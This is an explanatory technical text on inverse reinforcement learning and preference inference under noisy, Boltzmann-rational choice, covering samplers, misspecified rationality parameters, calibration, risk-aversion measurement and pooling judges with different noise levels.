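Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, did this with β unknown. Their general result allows any prior over how a person with given rewards might behave. They then assumed that the person is Boltzmann-rational, so that R and β together determine the policy, and averaging over policies becomes averaging over β. The probabilities of where actions lead appear in the likelihood of every candidate and cancel. The sampler, a standard type known as Metropolis–Hastings, keeps a current pair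 of R and β and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a new reward function from the prior P(R).
2. Draw a new β from a Gamma distribution, a family of distributions over the positive numbers.
3. Solve the decision process for the new reward function to get Q for every action in every state, and use the Boltzmann-rational formula with the new β to turn these into a policy.
4. Multiply together the probabilities that this policy gives to the observed actions. The product is the likelihood of the new pair.
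5. If the new likelihood is higher than that of the current pair, move to the new pair. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay. Either way, record the pair that is now current.

Because the proposals come from the prior and the acceptance rule depends on the likelihood, the sampler ends up visiting each pair in proportion to prior times likelihood, which is the joint posterior. To get the marginal posterior of R, the observer simply ignores the β in each recorded pair. (The published pseudocode also divides the likelihood by the prior density. This conflicts with the derivation in the same paper, and an observer who followed it literally would cancel out the prior.)

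Suppose the sampler's current pair for the tea drinker is "tea is worth 1 more" and β = 1. If the sampler proposes β = 2 with the same preference, it accepts with probability 0.0051 / 0.0059, or 87%. It accepts a proposal of β = 5 less than 1% of the time, and a proposal of indifference 17% of the time. From indifference, it always accepts a move back to the preference with β = 1.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used the Gamma(1,1) distribution in their experiments. Its density is exp(−β), so β has a mean of 1 and a 95% probability of being below 3. With this prior the tea example has an exact answer. Writing everything in terms of p, exp(−β) equals (1 − p)/p and dβ equals dp / (p(1 − p)), so the average likelihood is

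∫ p⁸(1 − p)² exp(−β) dβ = ∫ p⁶(1 − p)² dp ≈ 0.0036

where β runs from 0 to infinity and p from ½ to 1. The odds in favour of the preference are again about 3.7 to 1, and the sampler would spend about 79% of its time there. The four equally weighted values happened to be a good stand-in for this smooth prior.

### What the experiments show

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the sampler on two kinds of simulated task. In the random decision problems, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the states, with some overlap. In the random mazes, a move succeeded 70% of the time and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring square. A simulated demonstrator acted Boltzmann-rationally with respect to the true rewards. Each method inferred a reward function from a record of the demonstrator's actions, then computed the best policy for that function. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis scored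 each method by how far its policy fell short of the best possible one under the true rewards, summed over all states.

The sampler drew 10,000 pairs in each run and discarded the first 2,000, which might still have depended on the starting point. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis averaged the results over 100 randomly generated environments. They compared the sampler with three earlier methods: Ng and Russell's linear program from 2000, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, and Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method.

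The sampler's policy did better than the demonstrator's in every setting, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. This is possible because the demonstrator's mistakes are random, and a policy computed from the inferred rewards does not repeat them. The sampler also improved substantially as the record of behaviour grew longer. None of the three earlier methods beat the demonstrator on average, though Syed and Schapire's method roughly matched it. A second sampler, which also inferred the sequence of rewards the demonstrator had received, beat the demonstrator less consistently.

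These results show that inferring R and β together can work well, but not how much of the benefit comes from averaging over β. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did not run their own sampler with β fixed, and the earlier methods differed from it in several ways at once. For example, the linear program needs the demonstrator's policy as an input, so they first had to estimate that policy from the record. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis describe Ramachandran and Amir's method as scoring a reward function well if the chosen actions have high Q, without comparing them to the actions the demonstrator passed over, and they attribute its poor results to a restrictive prior. The demonstrator was also exactly Boltzmann-rational, as the sampler assumed.

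Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, came closer to isolating the effect of β. They simulated people who steered a robot across a map with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. Each person had weights on these features that summed to 1, and one of six noise levels, from β = 0.1 to β = 100. The observer considered between 5 and 20 possible sets of weights, paired each with all six noise levels, and updated the probability of every pair after each trip. It estimated the weights by averaging over β. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with β fixed at a value from the wrong part of the range, such as a low value for a skilled driver.

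After 20 trips, the regret of the inferred weights was about 100 times as large when β was fixed at the wrong value. Regret measures how far the values of states under the inferred weights differ from the true values. When the observer instead fixed the weights at a wrong set and estimated only β, the estimates of β were often too high or too low.

The comparison is with a deliberately bad guess, so it shows how much harm a large mistake about β can do. A sensible guess would have done better. The true combination of weights and β was also always on the observer's list. When Carreno-Medrano and colleagues simulated people whose combination was not on the list, regret under joint inference was about six times as large. Averaging over β protects the observer only against noise levels that the prior includes.

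Some noise levels are also hard to tell apart. Five trips were usually enough to show whether a driver's skill was high, medium or low, while good estimates of the weights took about 15. Even after 20 trips, the observer could not distinguish a β of 0.1 from a β of 0.2, since both drivers moved almost at random. This did little harm to the inferred weights, because the regret for unskilled drivers was close to zero.

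### How much the prior on β matters

A bad prior can do as much damage as a bad default value. If the observer of the tea drinker had considered only β = 5, 10, 20 and 50, averaging would have favoured indifference by 92 to 1, compared with 23 to 1 for β = 5 alone. The two coffees are even less probable at the three higher values, which therefore add almost nothing to the average, and giving them weight reduces the contribution of β = 5.

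In many statistical problems the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. Here it need not, because choices reveal only the product βR. Suppose unlimited data have shown that βΔ is 1.39, where Δ is the amount by which tea is worth more than coffee. Each possible Δ then goes with exactly one β, namely 1.39/Δ. If the priors on Δ and β are independent, the posterior density of Δ is

p(Δ | D) ∝ p(Δ) × p(β = 1.39/Δ) × 1/Δ

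The factor 1/Δ appears because a small range of βΔ with width ε corresponds to a range of β with width ε/Δ. The formula still contains both priors, and no further data will be added.

If both priors have the exponential shape of Gamma(1,1), with means m_Δ and m_β, the posterior median of Δ is √(1.39 × m_Δ / m_β). When both means are 1, the observer's median estimate is that tea is worth 1.18 more than coffee, with a 90% probability that the true difference is between 0.44 and 3.2. If the observer expects more careful people and sets m_β to 5, the median drops to 0.53, and even a million more mornings of data would not change either median.

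If β is positive and constant, the prior on β has a lasting effect only on the absolute size of the inferred rewards, which matters in comparisons between people. With enough data, averaging over β does not change the order of the options or the ratios between value differences. If the prior also allows negative β, for people who tend to pick the worse option, the data no longer determine even the order.

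Researchers can remove this dependence by fixing the scale of the rewards. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues made the weights add up to 1, and Abels and colleagues did the same with the absolute values of the weights on money, equality and the environment. The prior on β then has less influence as varied choices accumulate, but its influence can still be strong when there is little data. Abels and colleagues put their prior on 1/β instead of β, using half of a bell curve with a scale of 0.05. This gives β only about a 5% probability of being below 10, so the observer starts out expecting choices to follow the values closely.

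### What the averaging costs

For a given reward function, averaging over β takes little computation in the standard Boltzmann-rational model, because Q does not depend on β. The observer can compute Q once and recalculate only the choice probabilities for each value of β. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used a version of the model in which the value of an action also reflects how random the person's later actions will be, so the observer must compute a new set of values for each β.

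Searching over reward functions takes the most computation. Computing Q from the rewards requires solving a planning problem, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's sampler does this for every pair it proposes. With 10,000 pairs per run and 100 runs, one experimental setting requires solving a million planning problems. The sampler also becomes less efficient as the record grows, because it draws every proposal independently from the prior and fewer of these draws fit the record well enough to replace the current pair.

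High values of β make the search harder still. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, inferred rewards that depend on past events, such as a reward for delivering coffee to an office after fetching it. They set β to 50 in all their experiments. At that level, a choice worth 1 less than the best lowers the likelihood by a factor of about exp(50), so two similar reward functions can have very different likelihoods, and the search gets stuck on the first good one it finds. If β is too low, reward functions that fit the record badly start to look plausible. Topper and colleagues recommend raising β if the inferred rewards fit poorly in trial runs, which amounts to an informal plug-in estimate. They kept β high and reduced the differences in likelihood during the search.

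Newer methods save time by approximating the posterior with a neural network instead of sampling from it. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns rewards from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops together. On small grid worlds, it took about 5 seconds, compared with 155 for sampling, and the results were similar or better. Sampling was impractical on larger control tasks. The method requires a noise level for each kind of feedback. Baur and colleagues normally assume that these levels are known, but mention that the observer could also infer them, given plausible priors.

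*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids repeated planning by approximating the posterior of Q and deriving the rewards from it, which takes only a subtraction. This makes it fast enough to learn from the raw screen images of Atari games. In its main experiments, the observer used the same β that had generated the demonstrations (2 in the grid worlds, 3 in a moon-landing game and 5 in a driving simulator), but this value is unknown when the demonstrators are real people.

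Averaging over β is therefore possible but not yet standard in Bayesian IRL. It is more common where researchers want to explain behaviour as well as learn rewards from it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes each possible person by their utilities, beliefs, noise level and how steeply they discount the future, and computes a joint posterior over all four. Abels and colleagues averaged over β and four other features of behaviour: discounting, planning only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the previous action, and occasional random choices. To help separate noise from preference, they had the language models play 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times each.

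When they instead assumed that the models planned perfectly and almost never erred, their predictions of choices in new scenarios became worse on every measure. That comparison removes all five features at once, so it does not show how much β contributed. Abels and colleagues also caution that even when preferences and behaviour are fitted jointly, there may be more than one way to divide the explanation between them.

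## Assuming a fixed noise level

An observer who neither averages over β nor estimates it has to assume a value, written β̂. β̂ will almost never be exactly right. Whether the error matters depends mostly on what fixes the size of the inferred rewards.

### When a wrong value is harmless

If the true β is the same for every choice, a wrong β̂ only rescales the inferred rewards and doesn't change how plans rank, provided the rewards can grow or shrink enough to offset the error. Often they can't, because a prior, a limit on the rewards or some other kind of data already constrains their size.

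When β̂ is wrong, the harm done by a prior over values is usually temporary. Suppose the observer's prior for the difference in value between tea and coffee is a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If β̂ = 0.1, the observer expects the person to pick tea between about 45% and 55% of the time. If β̂ = 5, the same prior gives a better than even chance that the person picks the same drink at least 95% of the time. A wrong β̂ therefore makes the range of choice frequencies implied by the prior too narrow or too wide. As choices accumulate, they outweigh the prior, and only the harmless error of scale remains.

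With other data, assuming the wrong noise level can do lasting harm. In the earlier example with payments, tea was worth 50p more than coffee and β was 2.8 per pound. A host who sees only the choices between drinks, and assumes a β of 1 per pound, correctly infers that the person prefers tea but overestimates the difference in value at £1.39. The host would therefore expect the person to refuse an offer of £1 to drink coffee more often than not, but the person would accept it 80% of the time.

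Limiting the rewards also causes lasting errors. If the observer fixes both β̂ and the scale of the rewards, as in some of Chen and Liu's tests, rescaling the rewards can no longer compensate for a wrong β̂.

### What the posterior settles on

If the rewards cannot absorb the error, no candidate predicts the person's choices correctly, and the model is misspecified. The posterior still settles on something as the record grows. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a candidate predicts, tells us what:

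D(q‖p) = Σ_a q(a) × ln(q(a) / p(a))

Here q(a) is how often the person picks option a, and p(a) is the probability the candidate assigns to it. The divergence is zero if q(a) and p(a) are equal for every option and positive otherwise.

After n independent choices, the logarithm of a candidate's likelihood is about n × Σ q(a) ln p(a), which equals n × (Σ q(a) ln q(a) − D(q‖p)). The first term in the brackets is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The odds of candidate 1 against candidate 2 therefore change by a factor of about

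exp(n × [D(q‖p₂) − D(q‖p₁)])

This factor grows without limit, however small the difference in the square brackets. The posterior therefore concentrates on the candidate with the smallest divergence, as long as the prior gave that candidate some probability. The true reward function has the smallest possible divergence, zero, when the model is correct. But if the model is misspecified, the candidate with the smallest divergence may have quite different rewards from the true ones.

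For someone who picks tea 80% of the time, with β̂ fixed at 5, the divergence is 0.51 if tea is worth 1 more than coffee and 0.19 if the person is indifferent. This difference gives the odds from the last section, 23 to 1 for indifference after ten mornings. After a hundred mornings at the same rate, the odds are over 40 trillion to 1, so more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

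The closest candidate can also get the ratios between values wrong, whereas a pure error of scale preserves them. Suppose a person with a β of 1 values tea above coffee by 0.8 and toast above porridge by 0.6, so they pick tea 69% of the time and toast 65% of the time. The observer has unlimited data and requires the squares of the two values to add up to 1, as this person's do (0.64 + 0.36).

| Assumed β | Inferred value of tea over coffee | Inferred value of toast over porridge | Ratio |
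|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 5.9 |

With β̂ = 5, the observer has to predict at least one of the choices far too confidently. One badly wrong prediction fits the data better than two fairly wrong ones, so the best fit assigns almost all the value to tea. After a hundred choices of each kind, the odds against the true values are typically about 50 million to 1. A host who relied on the result would serve this person tea once rather than toast twice, although the person would prefer the toast.

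By contrast, if the observer assumes a fifth of the true β, the ratio hardly changes, but the observer becomes confident more slowly. The observer needs five times as many answers as with the correct β to reach the same odds that the values are 0.8 for tea and 0.6 for toast rather than the reverse.

### Why overestimates do more damage

Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their experiments and offered three propositions to explain it. The most useful one concerns mistakes. Suppose a person picks option c when a better option c* was available. The probability of that choice under the true reward function R is exp(β̂R(c)) divided by a sum, and one of the terms in the sum is exp(β̂R(c*)). Dropping all the other terms can only make the fraction larger, so

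P(c | R, β̂) ≤ exp(−β̂ × [R(c*) − R(c)])

The likelihood of the person's true values therefore falls exponentially as the assumed rationality β̂ rises. If the mistake lowered the person's utility by 1, this likelihood is at most 37% with β̂ = 1, 0.7% with β̂ = 5 and 0.005% with β̂ = 10.

Correct choices cannot make up for the support that the true reward function loses when the person makes a mistake and β̂ is high. When the person picks the better of two options, the likelihood of that choice under the true reward function is between one half and 1 for any β̂. Raising β̂ from zero can therefore at most double this likelihood, but it can shrink the likelihood assigned to a single mistake by an arbitrarily large factor.

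Another proposition is that if the person is perfectly rational, the true reward function has the highest likelihood whatever β̂ is. This is not true in general, and the published proof is wrong because it leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. Suppose there are two candidate reward functions, one in which tea is better by 0.5 and one in which it is better by 1, and the first is true. A perfectly rational person always picks tea. With β̂ = 1, each choice of tea has a probability of 62% under the true candidate and 73% under the false one, so the false candidate fits better. The argument needs only the weaker claim in the previous paragraph, which does hold. A low β̂ never makes a perfectly rational person's choices look like strong evidence against the truth.

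The remaining proposition is that the observer grows more confident as β̂ increases. Ghosal and colleagues prove it for the two extremes. When β̂ is 0, the posterior equals the prior, and as β̂ goes to infinity, the posterior rules out every reward function except those under which the person's choice was the best available. Between these extremes, confidence does not always rise with β̂. For example, tea might be better than the alternative by either 0.1 or 10, with equal prior probability. After the person chooses tea once, the odds are still even if β̂ is 0, about 2 to 1 in favour of the larger difference if β̂ is 1, and almost even again if β̂ is 100. But confidence usually does rise with β̂, as they describe, and this is harmful when the confidence is based on a mistake.

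Their advice is to err on the low side if a good estimate of β is not available.

### Calibrating on known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues also tested what an observer gains by measuring β first. Their simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. Each move had a 10% chance of going astray. The reward function gave each colour a value, and the squares of the four values added up to 1, so the scale was fixed. The observer considered 1,000 possible reward functions.

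The people gave three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the person steered through the grid. In a comparison, they picked the better of two routes. In an emergency stop, they saw a robot's planned route and chose when to halt the robot. The probability of halting it at a given point was proportional to the exponential of β times the reward collected up to that point.

To calibrate β, the observer first gave the person four randomly chosen reward functions and asked for feedback five times on each. Because the observer knew the rewards, β was the only unknown, and the observer chose the value that made the 20 responses most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero shows that, at this value, the model predicts the same average reward as the person's choices had.

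If someone chooses 20 times between £1 and nothing and takes the pound 18 times, the fitted β is ln(18/2) ≈ 2.2 per pound. With so few choices, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.8 to 3.6. If the person had taken the pound every time, the fitted β would be infinite. In the grid experiments, the average error in the fitted β was only 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the kind of feedback.

After calibration, the observer asked for five more pieces of feedback, this time about an unknown reward function, and planned a route using the posterior mean of the rewards. Ghosal and colleagues scored the route by its regret, on a scale where 0 is as good as the best possible route and 1 is no better than moving at random. They compared an observer that assumed β̂ = 1, one that used the fitted value, and one that was given the true β.

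When the simulated people were very noisy, so that β̂ = 1 was an overestimate, the fitted value led to much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true β. This held for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. When the people were more reliable than the default implied, all three values led to similar regret, even though the rewards inferred with the default had a larger squared error. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to constants, since adding the same amount to every reward can leave the best route unchanged. Averaging may also contribute, because the mean of many different candidate rewards is smaller than any one of them, and the overall size of the rewards doesn't affect which route is best.

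### When the person is biased

So far the simulated people were exactly Boltzmann-rational. Ghosal and colleagues then gave them three biases, one at a time. Short-sighted people discounted future rewards too steeply. People with an "extremal" bias paid attention mainly to the most intense reward along a route. Optimists overestimated the probability of good outcomes, and pessimists overestimated the probability of bad ones. Each person was still Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, but with respect to these distorted values. Two observers knew nothing of the bias, and one used β̂ = 1 while the other used a fitted value. A third observer, included for comparison, knew the bias exactly.

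With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted people and for those with the extremal bias, even though the default of 1 was the value used in the simulation. Distant rewards hardly count for a short-sighted person, who therefore sees many moves as almost equally good and chooses among them nearly at random. An observer who uses the correct discount factor sees frequent mistakes, which a lower β describes fairly well. Lowering the default to 0.5 brought its results closer to those of the fitted value, and raising it to 5 made them worse. When people had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted value and 0.05 for the observer who knew the biases.

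Fitting β did not help with optimism, because an optimist's mistakes are all biased in the same direction and noise describes them poorly. The fitted β also varied a lot between reward functions, so a value measured on the practice tasks did not transfer to other tasks. At the most extreme levels of optimism and pessimism, the Boltzmann-rational model fitted the behaviour badly under every candidate reward function.

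A good fit did not guarantee success either. When the person was extremely short-sighted (a discount factor of 0.1), the fitted β was stable across tasks and the model matched the behaviour closely. The observer still did worse than one who knew about the bias, because nearly all the candidate reward functions matched the behaviour equally closely.

The benefit of fitting β also depended on the type of feedback. For short-sighted people, fitting β helped substantially with comparisons but only slightly, and not significantly, with emergency stops. In a small three-lane driving simulator, it again helped with short-sightedness and the extremal bias.

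### Which question to ask next

The assumed β also matters when the observer can choose what to ask. The best question is the one expected to narrow the posterior most, and which question that is depends on how noisy the person's answers are.

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative kind of feedback when the person is fairly reliable, since the person picks one course of action out of all the possible ones. When the person is noisy, comparisons are more informative, even if β is the same for both kinds of feedback.

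For example, suppose a café offers 20 drinks. A customer values either tea at 1 and coffee at −1 or the reverse, and the other 18 drinks at 0. With β = 0.5, a customer who prefers tea and can order anything picks one of the other 18 drinks 89% of the time, and the observer learns nothing from that choice. If the observer offers only tea and coffee, the customer picks tea 73% of the time, and the observer learns something from either answer. With β = 5, a customer who prefers tea and can order anything picks tea 89% of the time. If the observer doesn't know which drinks the customer cares about, letting a reliable customer order anything is far more useful than asking about two drinks the customer probably doesn't care about.

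Ghosal and colleagues separated the two roles of β by letting the observer use the correct value for choosing questions, for interpreting the answers, for both or for neither. In one test, the default was 1 for every type of feedback, while the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. The correct value mattered mainly for choosing questions, because it led the observer to ask for comparisons. Interpreting those with the default did little harm, since it only underestimated β. In another test, the default was 10 and the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The observer mostly asked for demonstrations whether or not it used the correct β to choose, and the harm came from interpreting them with too high a β.

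These findings count against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons, at least as a general rule. Which type of feedback is most informative also depends on how much is collected. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) considered people who make no errors. In their illustration with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most. But they proved that with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow it down further than demonstrations, corrections or stops.

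### Real people, and the limits of calibration

Ghosal and colleagues finished with a study of seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were shown on screen as points per colour. To make the demonstrations hard, the researchers had the game advance six steps a second and keep the piece moving in its last direction unless the person pressed a key. The comparisons had no time limit.

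The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and then inferred the fifth as if it were unknown, which gave 35 trials. Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and most clearly when the observer could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so if the tests treated them as independent, the p-values are too small.

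In this study, as in the simulations, people pursued a reward function that the researchers gave them. Calibration relies on this, and assumes that people can adopt a given reward function and will then err as often as they do when pursuing their own aims. Ghosal and colleagues call this an open problem. They note that the approach has worked in a driving simulator but may be hard to use elsewhere, and that researchers could instead fit β while averaging over the unknown rewards.

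Units also matter, because a β measured in points applies to someone's own values only if the observer knows how many points those values are worth. This wasn't a problem in the grid world, where every reward function had the same size by construction. Elsewhere, the observer would need a common unit such as money to link the practice task to the real one.

### How the amount of data changes the picture

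*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave the learner the true β in its main experiments, but it also tested wrong values. It used four values of β that produced clearly different behaviour in small grid worlds, from random to optimal. It tested all 16 pairings of true and assumed values, with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. It then compared how much probability the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action.

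*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that, with few demonstrations, results were best when the assumed β was lower than the true one. With more demonstrations, the results depended more on the assumed β. Overall, slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it.

A low β̂ helps when data is scarce, probably because a handful of actions can otherwise pull the method's approximate posterior too far. Lowering β̂ weakens the pull of each action, much as a narrower prior would. This benefit should shrink as the amount of data grows. However, the test measures how well the learner matches the demonstrator's behaviour, and two quite different reward functions can match it equally well.

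### Errors that look like caution

Economists faced the same problem when they measured risk aversion, the preference for a safe option over a risky one that pays more on average. Several experiments had found that people who score lower on tests of cognitive ability are more risk averse. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) showed that this link may come from errors in people's choices. They found that people with higher scores were less risk averse in one set of choices and more risk averse in another.

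Both sets were lists of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with each lottery decided by a coin toss. In the first list, the safer lottery always paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The riskier one paid 5 or 60 crowns in the first row, and its higher prize rose row by row to 220. Someone who cares only about the average payout takes the safer lottery twice and then switches, because from the third row on the riskier lottery pays more on average. Researchers commonly count the safe choices and read a high number as risk aversion. This treats every choice as deliberate, which amounts to assuming that β is infinite.

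Suppose a person whose correct number of safe choices is k picks at random in a fraction e of the rows. They make a safe choice with probability 1 − e/2 in k of the rows and e/2 in the other 10 − k, so the expected number is

k(1 − e/2) + (10 − k) × e/2 = k + e(5 − k)

Errors pull the number of safe choices towards five. In the first list, the correct number for most people is below five, so errors make them look more cautious than they are. The second list has different prizes, which move the switch later. Someone who cares only about the average payout makes five safe choices there, and a mildly risk-averse person makes more, so errors make the risk-averse person look bolder.

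The table also includes a mildly risk-averse person, whose utility for x crowns is proportional to x^0.75. That degree of risk aversion is about the average the researchers estimated for their participants.

| Person | Safe choices, first list | Safe choices, second list |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the average, no errors | 2 | 5 |
| Cares only about the average, random in 40% of rows | 3.2 | 5 |
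| Mildly risk averse, no errors | 3 | 6 |
| Mildly risk averse, random in 40% of rows | 3.8 | 5.6 |

Although the two mildly risk-averse people have identical preferences, the careless one appears more cautious than the other on the first list and bolder on the second.

The numbers come from a 2013 working paper by Andersson and colleagues. Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of adults aged 18 to 80 to take part online. In 2008, 2,334 people responded to the first list, and 1,396 of them returned for the second a year later. They also had ten minutes to solve 20 puzzles that involved completing a pattern of symbols. The researchers left out anyone who picked the same side in every row.

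People who solved more puzzles made fewer safe choices in the first list (a correlation of −0.07) and more in the second (+0.11). Among the 905 people who remained in both samples, the correlations were −0.12 and +0.08. All four are small but statistically significant. A real link between ability and risk aversion would not change sign with the prizes on the list, so the correlation in at least one list must reflect something other than preferences.

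The working paper then combined the lists and estimated risk aversion and noise together. Under the assumption that everyone had the same noise level, each extra puzzle solved was associated with slightly lower risk aversion. When noise could vary with ability, age, education and personality, this association halved and was no longer significant, while people with higher scores were clearly less noisy. This evidence is weaker than the reversal between the lists, because the estimate with a fixed noise level was only marginally significant. In a later analysis with a different model of errors, the same researchers again found that ability was related to noise and not to risk aversion.

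People with lower test scores are less likely to own shares. This may not be a problem if they dislike risk, but if they are making mistakes, clearer financial products or better information could leave them better off by their own standards.

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2018) reviewed the wider literature in *On the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Risk Preference* and found that people with higher cognitive ability tend to avoid harmful risks and accept advantageous ones, a pattern that noise alone does not obviously predict. They also point out that noise can hide a real link as well as create a false one. In the Danish data, for example, older people made noisier choices, and their slightly lower risk aversion appeared only when the working paper allowed for this noise.

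Two meta-analyses have since pooled the experiments. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* covers 30 studies and finds no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. It attributes the apparent links to tasks in which errors are mistaken for a preference. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* separates lotteries with gains, losses, and both, and finds a weak negative link that does not appear in all three groups. The weak link could be real, but according to Andersson and colleagues, several of the studies that first reported it used choice lists like their own first one, which make careless people look cautious, and pooling such studies would not remove the bias.

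## Combining judgements from people with different noise levels

Most of the examples so far involve one person, but many datasets pool the answers of hundreds of people, some careful and some not. Even if each person is Boltzmann-rational, their pooled answers usually don't fit the Boltzmann model.

Suppose a group of judges compares two options, A and B, with a baseline C. All of them agree that C is worth 0, B is worth 0.2 and A is worth 1. Half the judges have a β of 5, and the other half answer at random. The careful judges pick B over C 73% of the time and A over C 99.3% of the time, while the random judges pick each option half the time. In the pooled answers, B therefore beats C 61.6% of the time and A beats C 74.7% of the time. An observer who assumes that everyone has a β of 1 turns these percentages into values:

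- B: ln(0.616 / 0.384) ≈ 0.47
- A: ln(0.747 / 0.253) ≈ 1.08

A is really worth five times as much as B, but now seems worth only 2.3 times as much. A different β would not correct this ratio, because it would multiply both values by the same factor. The random judges cause the distortion by keeping the pooled percentage below 75% however good an option is, which shrinks large differences in value more than small ones.

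The judges' answers about A and B also show that no single β fits. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the log-odds of A over C should equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. In this pool, the judges prefer A to B 74.1% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.05. Adding the log-odds of B over C, 0.47, gives 1.52, but the log-odds of A over C are only 1.08.

The error matters whenever a decision depends on how strong the preferences are. Someone might have to choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A 30% of the time and C otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and B is worth 0.2, so they should take the gamble. With the fitted values, the gamble is worth 0.3 × 1.08 ≈ 0.32 and B is worth 0.47, so the observer would recommend B.

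The single-β fit kept A and B in the right order because the same mix of judges compared both with C. If different judges see different options, even the order can be wrong. Suppose A is worth 0.5, B is worth 0.3 and C is worth 0. People with a β of 1 compare A with C, and people with a β of 3 compare B with C. The log-odds of choosing each option over C are 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for A and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for B, so a single-β fit ranks B above A. This could happen if a company sent long technical answers to raters who skim and short answers to raters who read closely. The fitted model would then favour short answers, even though all the raters agree that the long ones are better.

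### A noise level for each judge

The obvious remedy is to give each judge j a separate β_j while keeping one set of values for everyone. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for estimating the βs and the values together. If the judges share values, the observer can infer the ratios between their βs from their choices, without a calibration task. In the example with the reversed ranking, suppose the judges with a β of 1 also compare B with C. Their log-odds are 0.3, against 0.9 for the other group, so the other group's β must be three times as high. If that group had judged A, its log-odds would have been 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is higher than its 0.9 for B, so A is the better option.

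This works only if the judges' questions overlap, either directly or through a chain of other judges. In the original version of the example, no judge saw both options, so the figures of 0.5 and 0.9 could reflect different values or different βs. The absolute size of the βs also remains unknown, because choices depend only on the product βR. Yamagata and colleagues tested their method on advice about which actions to take, with an agent using the learned utilities as its rewards. The method did better than assuming equal rationality.

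An observer who knows each judge's β can weight their answers accordingly. When the observer fits the values by maximum likelihood, each answer's contribution to the gradient of the log-likelihood is proportional to β_j times the gap between the judge's choice and the model's prediction. For the same gap, an answer from a judge with a β of 5 therefore counts five times as much as one from a judge with a β of 1. Answers from a random judge, whose β is 0, have no influence. A judge with a negative β tends to pick the worse option, so their choice counts as evidence for the option they rejected.

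Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested such a model on paid online workers. Their algorithm alternates between updating the βs, which can range from −1 to 1, and updating the rewards. After each round, it rescales the rewards to a standard size and adjusts the βs to compensate. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgements of which of two photographed faces looked older. The researchers checked the resulting rankings against the people's real ages. A model without βs ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and adding a β for each worker raised this to 79.2%. On a smaller set of comparisons between reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%.

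The gain on the photographs was probably small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on easy pairs. Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers who answered at random, always picked the same side of the screen, or deliberately gave the wrong answer. As spammers rose to 44% of the workers, the rankings from models without βs got much worse, and those from models with a β for each worker worsened least.

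Allowing a negative β creates another ambiguity. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that reversing the sign of every reward and of every judge's β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The two solutions imply opposite behaviour, so the observer needs a further assumption, such as that most judges are trying to answer correctly.

### Demonstrators who differ, and noise that depends on the situation

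People who demonstrate a task can differ in their aims as well as their reliability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) models each demonstrator i with a precision β_i and a deviation ε_i. Demonstrator i acts Boltzmann-rationally for the reward r + ε_i instead of the true reward r.

Standard maximum-entropy IRL treats all the demonstrations as if they came from one person. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that, if everyone contributes the same number of demonstrations, the policy it fits earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward. This is because the method matches the average of certain features of their behaviour, such as distance travelled, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Their own method adjusts each ε_i until the model matches that person's record, and adjusts the shared reward to match an average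 that gives more weight to more precise people. It lowers β_i if the modelled person earns more reward than the real one did.

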